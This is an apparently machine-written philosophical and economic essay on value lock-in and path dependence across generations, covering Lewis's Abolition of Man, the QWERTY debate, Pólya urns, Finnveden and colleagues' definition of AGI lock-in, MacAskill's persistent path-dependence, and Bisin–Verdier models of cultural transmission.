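# Can One Generation Fix the Values of All Later Ones? Lock-in and the End State of Repeated Redesign

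## Lewis's argument that one generation could fix all later ones

In a 1943 lecture on education, the literary scholar C. S. Lewis claimed that if any one age gained "the power to make its descendants what it pleases", it would rule everyone who lived after it. The lecture was the last of three that he published as *The Abolition of Man* (1944). Lewis thought the last people would have the least power, contrary to the usual view that human power grows from century to century. He pictured "one dominant age" that would throw off the influence of its ancestors and then determine the character of all its successors.

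Lewis was thinking of people who breed and school other people. Writers on the long-term future now call a similar possibility value lock-in, roughly an event after which the values of those in power can vary far less than before. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith connects the two ideas in *On the abolition of man* (2024). He finds it "worryingly plausible", though far from certain, that fast technological progress, above all in artificial intelligence, could put some people alive today in much the position of Lewis's dominant age.

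### What Lewis was arguing against

Lewis began with a schoolbook, which *Quotations and Allusions in C. S. Lewis, The Abolition of Man*, by Arend Smilde, identifies as *The Control of Language*, a 1939 guide to reading and writing by Alex King and Martin Ketley. King and Ketley told pupils that a man who calls a waterfall sublime seems to be describing the waterfall but is really reporting his own feelings. Lewis feared that children who absorbed this would come to treat every value judgement as an unimportant report of feelings. He believed that some responses to the world are correct and others mistaken, and he used the Chinese word Tao, "the Way", for this belief and the traditional morality that goes with it.

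The teacher's position connects Lewis's waterfall example to the fate of later generations. A teacher who believes in the Tao passes on a standard that also binds the teacher, but one who regards values as products of biology and upbringing, and who learns how to produce them, has to decide which ones to produce. Lewis called people with that power the Conditioners. A reader can reject the Tao and still take his argument about power seriously, because it concerns who controls whom, and for how long.

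Lewis named "eugenics and scientific education" as the tools. Eugenics aimed to improve the supposed biological quality of a population by controlling who had children. *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* (Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2026) follows the organised British movement from the founding of a propaganda society in London in 1907. The movement won few laws. An Act of 1913 let the authorities indefinitely confine people they classed as "feeble-minded", but Parliament defeated a sterilisation bill in 1931. The United States went further, and its Supreme Court upheld forced sterilisation in 1927. In Germany, the eugenic measures of the 1930s opened the way to mass murder.

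Some geneticists thought breeding mattered far more than teaching. Reginald Punnett of Cambridge, whom Aylward and colleagues quote, compared education to manure on a pea plant, which helps the plant but doesn't change its offspring. This matters for Lewis's argument because a generation that works through schools needs each new set of teachers to carry on the work, while changes made through breeding last until something else alters what people inherit.

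Bertrand Russell, in *The Scientific Outlook* (1931), describes scientific education more fully than Lewis does. Russell imagined a world state in which experts used psychoanalysis, biochemistry and behaviourism (a psychology that explains conduct by training) to make ordinary children docile and content. Children the experts picked as future rulers would receive special diets and, before birth, chemical and heat treatment to raise their ability. Russell said that this future only partly matched his own wishes. David Papineau, in his preface to the book, notes that Russell expected progress in the science of human beings to come from Pavlov's laws of conditioning, and little from the study of heredity.

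### Descendants, values, redesign and lineages

Lewis wrote about human children, but his argument applies more widely, and it is easier to state if we use a few terms broadly.

A *descendant* is any being or system that earlier ones made or shaped. Examples include a daughter, a child whose genes a doctor has edited, an AI system that a company has trained, and a copy of someone's mind running on a computer, if anyone ever makes one.

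A being's *values* are the things it aims at or cares about for their own sake. A man who works overtime only to pay for his son's piano lessons values his son's happiness or the music, and the money is a means. Values include views about how one's own values may change, such as the hope never to become someone who neglects old friends.

*Redesign* is a deliberate change that one generation makes to the minds or values of the next, or that a being makes to itself. Parents who choose a strict religious school so that their children will believe are attempting a mild redesign. A child who picks up a taste for gambling from classmates has not been redesigned, because nobody planned the change. *The Invention of Man*, Gregory Jordan's (2008) reply to Lewis, gives an example of redesigning oneself in which a man who likes chocolate, but wishes he did not, uses some future technology to remove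 the liking.

A *lineage* is a being and all its descendants, such as a grandmother with her children and grandchildren, or an AI model with the later models its makers derive from it.

### The argument in steps

Lewis never numbered his premises. Laid out in order, they come to this:

1. Each generation shapes the values of the next. Lewis argues for this, and he adds that each generation also resists its predecessors, so far as it changes its surroundings and rebels against tradition.

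2. The power to shape the next generation grows. Lewis argues for this by asking who holds the powers that science provides. Aeroplanes, radio and contraceptives all give some people power over others, and contraception as a means of selective breeding gives the living power over the unborn. He concedes that educators had so far achieved little of what they planned. John Locke wanted children to have leaky shoes and no turn for poetry, and Lewis is grateful for the obstinacy of the real mothers, nurses and children who stood in the way of such schemes.

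3. One generation gains near-complete power over what its descendants value. Lewis assumes this. His key sentence starts from an "if", although he remarks that the final stage is perhaps not far off. Smilde, in the summary *C. S. Lewis*, spells out how much the assumption contains: a perfect genetic science, perfectly applied.

4. That generation uses its power. Lewis gives half an argument. He says that Conditioners who had stopped believing in duty would still act on impulse, but he does not show that their impulses would include a wish to settle the character of people centuries away. Carlsmith thinks that people in their position could decline to exert the influence in various ways. He sees less room for this with AI, since he doubts that the makers of an AI system can safely leave its values to chance.

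5. The descendants cannot or will not undo the result. Lewis mostly assumes this too. He says that the dominant age will have "pre-ordained" how later people use their machines, and that "if the eugenics are efficient enough" there will be no second revolt.

6. So that generation determines the values of everyone who comes later. This follows if everything above it holds. Lewis adds that only a minority of the dominant generation would do the choosing, so that a few hundred people would rule billions upon billions.

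### The separate claim that the result is not human

Lewis also believed that the process would leave no one human in the old sense. The Conditioners would lose their humanity by stepping outside the Tao, and he wrote of their subjects, "They are not men at all: they are artefacts."

This claim does not follow from the six steps, and it rests on an unusual test of what counts as human. Lewis allows that the Conditioners might choose to leave everyone else with the old idea of duty and the old reactions to it. These people could love their children, feel shame and laugh at jokes much as people do now. Their minds would be human-like in the ordinary sense, with the broad pattern of human feeling, motive, thought and experience. Lewis would still call them artefacts, because the Conditioners had manufactured their conscience for reasons of their own. His complaint is about where their values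 came from and what authority those values have, so we can learn little from it about what their minds would be like.

Jordan makes the opposite prediction. If benevolence is an essential human trait, as Lewis suggests, then people who can alter their own minds could make themselves more benevolent and, by that measure, more human. Jordan has no more evidence for this than Lewis has for his claim that redesigned people would be artefacts, but the disagreement shows that whether later generations are fixed and whether they remain human are separate questions. A dominant age could permanently fix its descendants as kindly, quarrelsome, recognisably human people, while a lineage that kept changing freely could still lose every human trait.

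### Why would the next generation not choose again?

The problem with the argument is in step 5. Suppose the thirtieth century gains full power over the values of the thirty-first. It also leaves behind its laboratories and knowledge, and Lewis says that later people will have "wonderful machines" in their hands. The thirty-first century can then make the thirty-second what it pleases, so Lewis's dominant age, the thirtieth century, has controlled only the thirty-first. Lewis argues that power over posterity must eventually shrink because people who live near the extinction of the species have few successors to rule. That is true, but it does not help him here, because the thirty-first century has nearly as many successors as the thirtieth.

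This gap closes if later generations either cannot or will not redesign their successors. They cannot if the tools or knowledge have been lost, or if a government punishes anyone who tries. They will not if nobody wants to, even though the tools may still exist. Russell's imagined state relies on both. When a gifted working-class youth stays loyal to former companions, the rulers prevent a revolt from spreading by sending the youth to the "lethal chamber". The rulers' own children are so loyal that it "will never occur" to them to question their order. Young scientists with upsetting ideas keep quiet until they hold senior posts, and by then, Russell thought, they would probably have forgotten the ideas.

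A single dissenter cannot change an arrangement protected by a real barrier, but one who turns up by accident can start changing an arrangement that lasts only because nobody wants to change it. However, people who still want the barrier have to maintain it, so "cannot" often depends partly on "will not."

Jordan recognizes the strength of the "will not" answer. He writes that technology might let people restore a mind to its earlier state, but that whether anyone would have a motive to do so depends on the changes already made. For its influence to last many generations, the dominant age has to fix more than its children's tastes. If it gives them a love of chess but no opinion about what *their* children should love, its influence may be gone by the grandchildren's generation. It also has to make them want to pass on both the love of chess and the wish to pass it on.

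The wish also has to survive being copied from one generation to the next. Jordan grants that motives may have a kind of inertia, but he lists influences that keep acting on them: other motives in the same mind, other people, and the surroundings. Even a small risk of failure in each generation adds up. If each generation has a 99% chance of keeping the founders' values intact, and the chances are independent, the values have about a 37% chance of lasting a hundred generations.

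It is unclear whether Lewis meant "cannot" or "will not". He calls later people "weaker", which suggests "cannot", but he also leaves them the machines and says their use is pre-ordained, which suggests "will not". His account of the Conditioners raises another problem for his argument. He says that without the Tao to guide them, they will act on impulses that come from such things as heredity, digestion and the weather. If a caste of Conditioners stays in charge indefinitely and each new set acts on its own impulses, the rest of humanity never escapes their rule, but the values they impose could change every few decades. For both the rule and the values to be permanent, the first Conditioners would have to condition the later ones as well.

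### Four courses a long series could take

Once every generation can redesign the next, the dominant age is only one in a series. Values across the series could settle, cycle, drift without end, or move in the direction selection favors. A toy example helps distinguish these four outcomes. A number from 0 to 10 represents how much a generation values obedience, and each generation sets the number for its children by some rule.

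Suppose parents always aim halfway between their own number and 6. Starting from 10, the series runs 8, 7, 6.5, 6.25 and so on, settling at 6. Parents at 6 leave their children at 6, so 6 is a fixed point, a state the process doesn't change.

Suppose instead that every generation reacts against its upbringing and gives its children 10 minus its own number. Strict parents at 8 raise lax children at 2, who raise strict children at 8. The series *cycles* and never settles, even though every generation follows the same rule.

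If each generation copies its own number but misses by one, up or down with equal probability, and the scale has no ends, the series *drifts*. It may stay in one region for a long time, but nothing keeps it there.

*Selection* needs more than one lineage. Take two groups of families that start out equal in number, one with a value of 8 and the other with 3. Every child copies its parents exactly, and the groups do not mix. If the first group raises three children for every two in the second, it makes up about 98% of the population after ten generations. The population's values have changed even though no family's have. Lewis leaves this possibility aside. He mentions that without a world state, power over nature will mean the power of one nation over others, but he then writes as though a single group of Conditioners had charge of the whole species. Russell came closer when he gave falling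 birth rates as one reason a scientific civilisation might be unstable.

Real cases can mix these courses. Jordan expects benevolent people to make themselves more benevolent. This amplification would settle if benevolence has an upper limit and might continue indefinitely if it doesn't.

Lewis's argument also assumes, without saying so, that the series settles at a point that depends on what the first
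generation wanted. Otherwise that generation would not be master of all the rest. Under the halfway rule, the series ends at 6 whether it starts from 10 or from 2, so it settles without the first generation having fixed anything. Jordan writes that everything in a process of self-modification would depend on the state of mind at the start. That is true if each generation copies its own values exactly, but false under the halfway rule.

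## What lock-in and path dependence mean

A process is *path dependent* when its later state depends on early events that could easily have gone differently. Exact copying of values is path dependent, but under the halfway rule the starting point stops mattering. The term comes from economics, where much of the argument about it has been over the layout of the typewriter keyboard.

### QWERTY and the side of the road

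Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, spent years rearranging the keys of his writing machine so that the bars carrying the letters would jam less often. The arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873 and finished the layout we call QWERTY. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, argued that its later success owed much to timing. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival layouts were appearing. Touch typing arrived late in the decade, and typists learned it on Remington's keys. Employers then did best to buy the machine most typists could use, which in turn made its layout the best one for typists to learn. Retraining typists was expensive, while changing a machine's keys was getting cheaper, so manufacturers adapted to the typists. By the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, even as better mechanisms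 were removing the original reason for the layout.

David thought the industry had settled on "the wrong system". He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on August Dvorak's rival layout supposedly paid for itself within ten days.

The economist Brian Arthur worked out how small events could decide a contest like this. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. If one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone else joins it, so a dog running into the road at the right moment might determine which side they all use.

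In Arthur's formal model, two equally common types of buyer arrive in random order and choose between technologies A and B. Suppose half the buyers rate A five points above B, half rate B five points above A, and each earlier adopter of a technology makes it worth one point more. At first all buyers follow their own taste, and A's lead goes up or down by one at random. Once A is more than five ahead, even the people who like B do better with A, and everybody buys A from then on. The same happens with B if it gets more than five ahead. Eventually one technology gets that far ahead, and which one depends on who arrived early. If extra adopters made a technology *less* useful, a technology that got ahead would lose buyers, and the order of arrival would stop mattering. The published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), adds that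 buyers who try to anticipate later choices can make lock-in more likely.

### Was QWERTY a mistake?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubted this history, and their paper *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak's layout. *Typing Errors* (1996), their article for general readers in Reason, describes the Navy study, which they tracked down. Fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak's layout got 75% faster, and eighteen given more QWERTY training got 28% faster. But the study measured the Dvorak group's gain from the first test score to the last, and the QWERTY group's gain from the average of the first four tests to the average of the last four. Averaging the early tests alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak owned the patent, was the Navy's top expert on time and motion studies and, according to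 a later investigator, ran the experiment himself.

A more careful government test in the 1950s found the opposite. Ten typists who switched to Dvorak's layout needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speeds, and then improved more slowly than ten matched typists who had stayed with QWERTY.

QWERTY may not have been much of an accident either. Kay's *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* examines how often a typist copying out *A Tale of Two Cities* on an 1896 Remington would have struck two neighbouring type bars in succession, which risked a jam. This would have happened about once every 860 words with QWERTY, once every 14 with an alphabetical layout, and once every 27 with Dvorak's layout. This matters more for our question than typing speed does, because if QWERTY would have beaten its early rivals on merit from almost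 any starting point, its victory was not path dependent, whatever happened afterwards.

Liebowitz and Margolis's later paper, *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, separates three claims that people often confuse. Early choices can have lasting effects that do no harm, or lasting effects that people regret but could not have foreseen. They can also leave people with a worse outcome that somebody could have avoided with the knowledge available. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the first two are common but think the third is rare, because anyone who knows of a better option can profit by organising the switch. In their example, Sony's Betamax video recorders had the American market almost to themselves for nearly two years, but VHS overtook them within months by offering longer recordings. Laboratory evidence also tends to support their view. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys*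 (2021) reports that Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for lasting inferior standards in market experiments and found none.

David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, argues that his critics changed the subject, because path dependence describes how a process runs and leaves open whether the result is good. He uses "lock-in" to mean that a system has entered a region it cannot leave without an outside shock, and that region may be the best one available. Many economists use the word differently. An encyclopedia entry on FindLaw explains that in this literature it means lock-in "to something bad".

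The critics have the stronger case on QWERTY, because the Navy study is too weak to support David's claim. His definition still holds, though, and railway gauge (the distance between the rails) is a better example of it. New railways have nearly always copied the gauge of the lines they connect to, even when their engineers favoured another, as EH.net's encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* explains.

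There is also reason to doubt that the cure Liebowitz and Margolis describe would work on values. An entrepreneur can break a bad standard because some customers would be happier with the alternative. If one generation has shaped its descendants to like what they have, there may be no such customers, since people designed to love obedience, for example, may not wish to love it less.

### An urn with two colours

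David compares the keyboard story to a *Pólya urn*, a standard example in probability theory. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. At each step, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour.

The chance of two reds in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance of two blues is the same, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. In general, after *n* draws, every number of reds from 0 to *n* has probability 1/(*n* + 1). In the long run, the share of red balls settles at a value that is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1.

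Now suppose the first two draws are both red. The urn holds three red balls and one blue. On the next draw the share of red will rise to 4/5 with probability 3/4, or fall to 3/5 with probability 1/4, and the average of these is

3/4 × 4/5 + 1/4 × 3/5 = 3/4.

The same thing happens at every later step, so the expected final share is also 3/4, up from 1/2 before the first draw. Red now has a 7/8 chance of ending up in the majority, although a final share of 10% is still possible.

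Early draws affect the final share of red far more than late ones. The first red draw raises the expected final share from 1/2 to 2/3. If the urn already holds fifty balls of each colour, another red draw raises it only from 0.5 to about 0.505. Once the urn holds 750 red balls and 250 blue, the final share has about a 95% chance of ending between 0.72 and 0.78. A long run of blue is still possible after that, but very improbable.

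If we instead add a ball of the other colour after each draw, the starting mix eventually stops mattering. Two red draws now leave one red ball and three blue, so the next draw is more likely to be blue, which would add a red ball. In the long run the share of red goes to 1/2, even if the urn began with 99 red balls and one blue. Probability theorists call such processes *ergodic*. The halfway rule behaves similarly but involves no chance.

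The ordinary Pólya urn usually ends with a mixture of colours, whereas the typewriter industry ended with one layout. David cites a theorem by Arthur and colleagues to explain the single layout. If being ahead brings a strong enough extra advantage, one colour's share will approach 100%, though nobody can predict which colour.

### Lock-in as a fall in uncertainty

Lock-in can be defined without mentioning barriers, as the urn with a thousand balls suggests. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, takes this approach in studying whether advanced AI could keep institutions stable for millions of years. It counts a feature of the long-run future as locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty about it before then and much less afterwards, with far fewer possibilities left that have more than a trivial probability.

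*Global value lock-in* applies this to values. Before the event, powerful actors might adopt many different values. After it, they all hold values from a much smaller part of that range, and it is very unlikely that any powerful actor in that civilisation will ever adopt values from outside that part. The lock-in is permanent if it lasts until the civilisation ends. Finnveden and colleagues also count shorter cases if they last at least millions of years and make a substantial difference to how good the future is.

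Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in from the viewpoint of an imagined observer who is very well informed and has watched millions of civilisations like ours, but who still treats things like the weather and the exact DNA of future people as random. Lock-in happens when the range of likely outcomes narrows for this observer. The definition doesn't use our own uncertainty because that could fall without anyone locking anything in. For example, we would be much less uncertain about the future if a philosopher proved that all thoughtful beings end up with the same values.

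Other definitions depend on what people are able to do. EA Forum's *Value lock-in* describes a state in which the values that determine the long-term future "can no longer be altered", and the philosopher Toby Ord has written of key aspects of a civilisation becoming almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this wording because it requires saying who has which options, which is difficult for beings built to dislike certain changes. Lewis's later generations, who hold the machines but may never want to use them differently, are a good example. A definition based on probability can treat "cannot" and "will not" alike. But as Finnveden and colleagues admit, it also fails to distinguish a hasty decision to freeze someone's current opinions from a society that remains willing to change its mind but has thought for so long that it is unlikely to.

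The philosopher Will MacAskill calls this the best definition of lock-in he knows, and still prefers another term. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published that August, he objects that "lock-in" suggests a state nobody can escape, when some of the most important cases involve people who could change course and don't. He also sees no sharp line between lock-in and weaker forms of path dependence, since nobody has said how large a fall in uncertainty has to be. His own term, *persistent path-dependence*, has three conditions:

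1. The effect is path dependent: it could easily not have occurred if history had gone another way.
2. It is extremely persistent. We should expect it to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, assuming that is long.
3. It predictably changes the expected value of the future, meaning how good we should expect the future to be on average.

Arthur's island shows why the last condition is needed. The side of the road people drive on is arbitrary and may last for centuries, but if left and right are equally safe, nobody should expect it to make the future better or worse. Even if one side were safer, no bystander could have known which side the dog would favour.

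### Four hard cases

Suppose a ruler could change the laws at any time but never will. If lock-in means that the laws "can no longer be altered", they are not locked in for the ruler, though they may be for everyone else. Under Finnveden and colleagues' definition, they are locked in for everyone, provided it was very probable in advance that the ruler would never change them. By that definition, the laws would not be locked in under a ruler who seriously considered reform every year and by luck never carried it out, even though historians might find the two reigns identical.

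A society that cycles forever is harder to classify. In the families that alternate between 8 and 2, no single value lasts, so a definition that required a fixed state would exclude them. But nobody in the series will ever hold a 5 or a 10, and the first generation is responsible, since a start at 7 would have produced an endless alternation between 7 and 3. This fits value lock-in well if many starting points were possible. Whether it meets MacAskill's last condition depends on what makes a society good or bad. The average is 5 in both cycles, so if only the average matters, the choice of cycle makes no difference to the value of the future, but the choice does matter if extreme strictness does special harm.

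Finnveden and colleagues count human extinction as a lock-in event, but it isn't an obvious example of *value* lock-in, because there may be no powerful actors left whose values we could describe. MacAskill adds that extinction may determine less about the future than people assume. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he gives roughly even odds that aliens would settle our part of the universe. These are guesses about events hundreds of millions of years away, so the odds deserve little weight. They do suggest that other civilisations could exist after humans were permanently gone.

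MacAskill's test case is a single dominant power, or *hegemon*, whose system of government keeps changing. Suppose that either the United States or China comes to dominate the world after superintelligent AI arrives. He thinks the regime might change dramatically in either case, and that it could still matter for the long run which country it was. If so, the event resembles drawing red twice at the start of the urn process. Little is locked in, because the final share could still be anything, but the expected result has shifted. If instead the regime changes so freely that after a few thousand years a Chinese start and an American start lead to the same spread of outcomes, the event mattered only temporarily.

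### Do all effects wash out?

Many people who care about the far future expect most effects to disappear in that way. They say that ideas spread and die, empires fall, and the consequences of anything we do now will *wash out* over a long enough period. They often make an exception for extinction. If they are right, it makes sense to work on human survival, but there is little point in trying to improve the distant future in other ways.

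MacAskill replies first that this position would also undermine a worry many of its holders share, that AI systems will take over from humanity. Those systems would probably go on to build a civilisation of their own, so anyone who calls the takeover a lasting loss is judging one long future to be worse than another. It is hard for someone who makes that judgement to refuse all comparisons between human futures.

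He accepts that almost everything has changed so far, but his main reply is that constant change in the past does not mean constant change forever. He gives the examples of a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always ends in one slot, and a ball that rolls over hills until it comes to rest in a valley.

The analogy shows that a long unsettled period can come before a permanent rest, so we can't conclude from past upheaval alone that the upheaval will continue. It doesn't show that history is this sort of process. A roulette ball stops because friction uses up its energy and nobody pushes it again. A marble in an egg box that someone keeps shaking may sit in one hollow for a while and then jump to another, for as long as the shaking goes on. To tell which of these history resembles, we need to know whether the disturbances will stop.

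MacAskill answers this elsewhere in his essay. He argues that past change has come mainly from death, imperfect control over the next generation, new inventions, rebellion and foreign rivals, and that future technology could weaken or remove all of these. His personal estimate is that the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possibilities are spread, will shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. If the technologies do not weaken these sources of change, the roulette wheel analogy gives no separate reason to expect things to settle.

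Finnveden and colleagues have a simpler argument for expecting society to settle eventually. If a society has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will almost certainly end up in one, given enough time. With a chance of one in ten thousand a year, the probability of avoiding it for 100,000 years is about one in 22,000. The argument holds only if the chance doesn't dwindle towards zero and the state is stable enough that society doesn't leave it again. It also doesn't show who, if anyone, gets to choose the state.

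Roulette is an awkward comparison on that last point. The result lasts until the next spin and could easily have been different, but no player can improve the odds of a chosen number. Knowing that the ball will stop does not help players bet, because they cannot tell where it will stop. To answer the wash-out objection in full, MacAskill needs the future to be more like the Pólya urn, where someone who sees two early red draws has good reason to expect more red at the end.

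## How values pass between generations, and what full control would change

MacAskill lists imperfect control over the next generation among the reasons societies have kept changing. Parents who want their daughter to share their religion can take her to services and pick her school, but they don't pick her friends, and at nineteen she may lose interest. Teachers, employers, broadcasters and governments also influence her, usually with different aims. Parents also influence her through their genes. Twin studies commonly attribute a third to a half of the differences in adult personality to genetic differences, and find some genetic influence on political and religious attitudes. But each parent passes on a random half of their genes, so the daughter may not inherit the tendencies her parents hoped for.

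Lewis was grateful for obstacles like these. A model of how values spread with the obstacles in place helps us see what would happen without them.

### A model of parents and strangers

The standard model in economics comes from *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences* (Bisin and Verdier, 2001), which adapted earlier work in biology and anthropology. In the model, every adult holds one of two values, *a* (obedience, say) or *b* (independence). Each parent has one child, who starts out with neither value. A parent of type *a* passes on obedience with probability d_a, and a parent of type *b* passes on independence with probability d_b. If the parent fails, the child copies an adult picked at random from the whole population, who might be a teacher, a neighbour or a singer.

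If a share q of the adults hold *a*, the change in that share over one generation is

q(1 − q)(d_a − d_b).

If 30 of 100 families are obedient, with d_a = 0.6 and d_b = 0.4, then 18 of the 30 children in obedient families learn obedience at home. The other 12 copy a stranger, and since 30% of strangers are obedient, 3.6 of them become obedient on average. Of the 70 children in independent families, 28 take after their parents and 42 copy a stranger, which makes another 12.6 obedient. The total is 34.2, so q rises from 0.3 to 0.342. The formula gives the same increase, 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.042.

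If the two success rates never change, a majority is obedient after five generations and more than 90% after fifteen, and independence eventually dies out. The same would happen, more slowly, if only 1% had been obedient at the start, because which trait takes over depends only on the sign of d_a − d_b.

### Why minorities try harder

That prediction fits badly with the many religious and ethnic minorities that have lasted for centuries. Bisin and Verdier write in their survey *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and Socialization* that this resilience motivates much of the research on the subject. Their own explanation is that parents choose how much effort to put into passing on their values.

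They assume "imperfect empathy": parents love their children but judge the children's lives by the parents' own values. An obedient parent therefore wants an obedient child, even if the child would be just as happy independent. Trying to pass on a value takes time and money, for example to live near families of the same faith, and it makes a difference only if the child would otherwise have picked up the other value from a stranger. An obedient parent has little reason to try when 95% of adults are obedient, because the child will almost certainly pick up obedience from strangers anyway. The parent has much more reason to try when only 5% are obedient, because a child left to strangers will almost certainly turn out independent.

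If the cost of effort rises with its square, the best choice for each group is

d_a = (1 − q)V_a and d_b = qV_b,

where V_a measures how much obedient parents would mind having an independent child, and V_b the reverse. Let V_a be 0.8 and V_b be 0.4. At q = 0.3, d_a is 0.56 and d_b only 0.12, so obedience spreads. At q = 0.9, d_a has dropped to 0.08 and d_b has risen to 0.36, so it shrinks. The two efforts are equal when

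q = V_a / (V_a + V_b) = 2/3,

and the population settles there from any starting mixture that contains both values.

So the model behaves like the halfway rule and unlike the Pólya urn. The final mixture is the same whether a group makes up 90% or 10% of the founding population. It depends on how much each group minds its children adopting the other's values, which Bisin and Verdier take as given. A generation able to redesign its children could change how much they care about what *their* children value, and that would change the final mixture.

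The lasting mixture also depends on the assumption that small groups try harder to pass on their values. If larger groups were more successful, perhaps because they can run their own schools, society would tend towards uniformity. A later review, *Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission* (Bisin and Verdier, 2023), discusses other cases in which variety disappears. If children average their parent's position with society's, everyone ends up with the same position. Jiabin Wu and a co-author studied a version with two extreme ideologies and a moderate one. When extremists object to the opposite extreme at least twice as much as to the centre, the moderates die out because they have the least reason to influence their children's views.

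### What full control does to the model

Bisin and Verdier rule out full control from the start. In their 2023 version, the cost of success becomes infinite as d approaches 1, so no parent reaches 1. Lewis imagines in his argument that somebody has full control.

Suppose first that both groups do, so that d_a and d_b are both 1. The change is then 0.3 × 0.7 × 0 = 0, and the population stays 30% obedient for ever. No child copies a stranger, so each lineage keeps its value, and the mixture can change only if one group has more children. Any other pair of equal success rates also gives zero change, but only on average. With both at 0.5, half the children copy strangers, so some families switch values in each generation, and the share holds steady only because the switches cancel out. In a village of a hundred families they would not cancel exactly, and over enough generations chance would eliminate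 one of the values.

If obedient parents have full control while independent parents stay at 0.4, obedience rises from 30% to 43% in one generation, passes 90% in the fifth and 99% in the eighth. Independent parents can't save their value by trying harder, because they lose some children as long as d_b is below 1, while obedient parents lose none. Even raising d_b to 0.99 only slows the spread of obedience, which then takes about 300 generations to reach 90%.

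They could save it by getting the same technology. But if they get it three generations late, the mixture freezes at 72% obedient, instead of the 30% it would have been if both groups had received it together. The mixture lasts only if both groups have full control, and it then stays as it was when the second group got the technology. This is strong path dependence, because a delay of a few decades in one group's access to a technology would permanently change how many people hold each value.

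Lewis and Russell worried more about the state than about parents. The model can represent a state that leaves families alone but chooses the role models children find outside the home. If all of these role models are obedient, obedience rises from 30% to 72% in one generation. Perfect parental control takes three generations to get that far. In each generation, 60% of the children of independent families become obedient, so independent families make up less than 5% of the population after three generations. A government could do this without Lewis's perfect eugenics, but it would have to control every influence outside the home, which no government has fully done.

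All of this assumes that parents use their control to copy their own values. In a model by Moti Michaeli and Jiabin Wu, which the 2023 review also describes, parents who expect other children to pull their child towards the middle may compensate by aiming for values more extreme than their own. Under some conditions, the groups then move further apart in every generation, without end. Full control would remove that reason for overshooting. But parents might have other reasons, such as wanting a child to be braver than they were, and then full control would make values change faster.

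### Do societies change their minds or their members?

Fixing children's values fixes a society's values only if the children keep them as adults. If most change in values so far has come from new people replacing old ones, then whoever controls the new people's values controls most of the change.

Vaisey and Lizardo (2016), in *Cultural Fragmentation or Acquired Dispositions?*, compared how well the year of the interview and the person's year of birth predicted Americans' answers to 164 questions from the national General Social Survey, covering 1972 to 2014. Most beliefs stayed fairly stable within each birth cohort, so the replacement of older cohorts by younger ones was usually the better explanation for change. Vaisey (2023) describes a well-known weakness of this design in the lecture slides *Cohorts and Cultural Change*. Any two of age, period and birth cohort determine the third,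 so the data alone can't fully separate their effects.

Following the same people over time avoids part of the problem. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used 183 items from panels that interviewed the same Americans three times over four years, between 2006 and 2014. They reasoned that if people really change their minds, the second answer should predict the third better than the first does. If people's answers only vary around a fixed opinion, the first and second should predict the third equally well.

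One question was whether a woman pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 gave a different answer at the second interview. If they were only wavering between answers, about half of them, or 129, would have given the new answer again at the third interview, but 147 did. That is evidence of lasting change in about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, and three-quarters of the other questions showed less. About 40% of the questions showed no sign of lasting change, and none showed it in more than 5% of people.

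Gay rights were an exception. Answers to all six questions on the subject showed adults changing their minds, while leading politicians were changing theirs. Opinion on legalising marijuana also changed a lot, but Kiley and Vaisey found that most of the change came from younger generations replacing older ones.

These results cover only four years, and careless answers look just like wobbling. More seriously for our purposes, Kiley and Vaisey point out that their method misses a shift that moves everyone the same way by the same amount, so a whole country could become more tolerant and still appear settled.

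Longer panel surveys show more change. Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, used surveys that ran for up to 36 years and found a lasting trend within individuals on 297 of 428 questions. But the trends were small, averaging about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 53rd percentile. Even if someone kept changing in the same direction at that rate, they would move about a third of a standard deviation over fifty years of adult life.

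Nearly everyone agrees that people change a bit, so Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues tried to settle the argument by measuring how much, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*. They took 609 items from seven panels in five countries and set aside the variation in the answers that looked like noise. Change within people during the survey accounted for 9.4% of the remaining variation on the median item, and 26% at most. The other 90% includes the effects of everything that happened to people before their first interview, which for someone who joined at sixty means four decades of adult life, so it can't all be credited to childhood.

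How easily people can discuss a subject also seems to affect how opinion on it changes. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement*, looked at 56 questions in eight countries from 1981 to 2020. Opinions on hard-to-discuss subjects tended to change through replacement, while on easier ones people were more likely to change their minds within their lifetimes. Attitudes to homosexuality changed more consistently across the countries than any others studied. Replacement alone will not change opinion much where the young resemble the old, and *Does support for the legal right to an abortion differ across generations*, a 2026 study, found relatively little difference between American generations.

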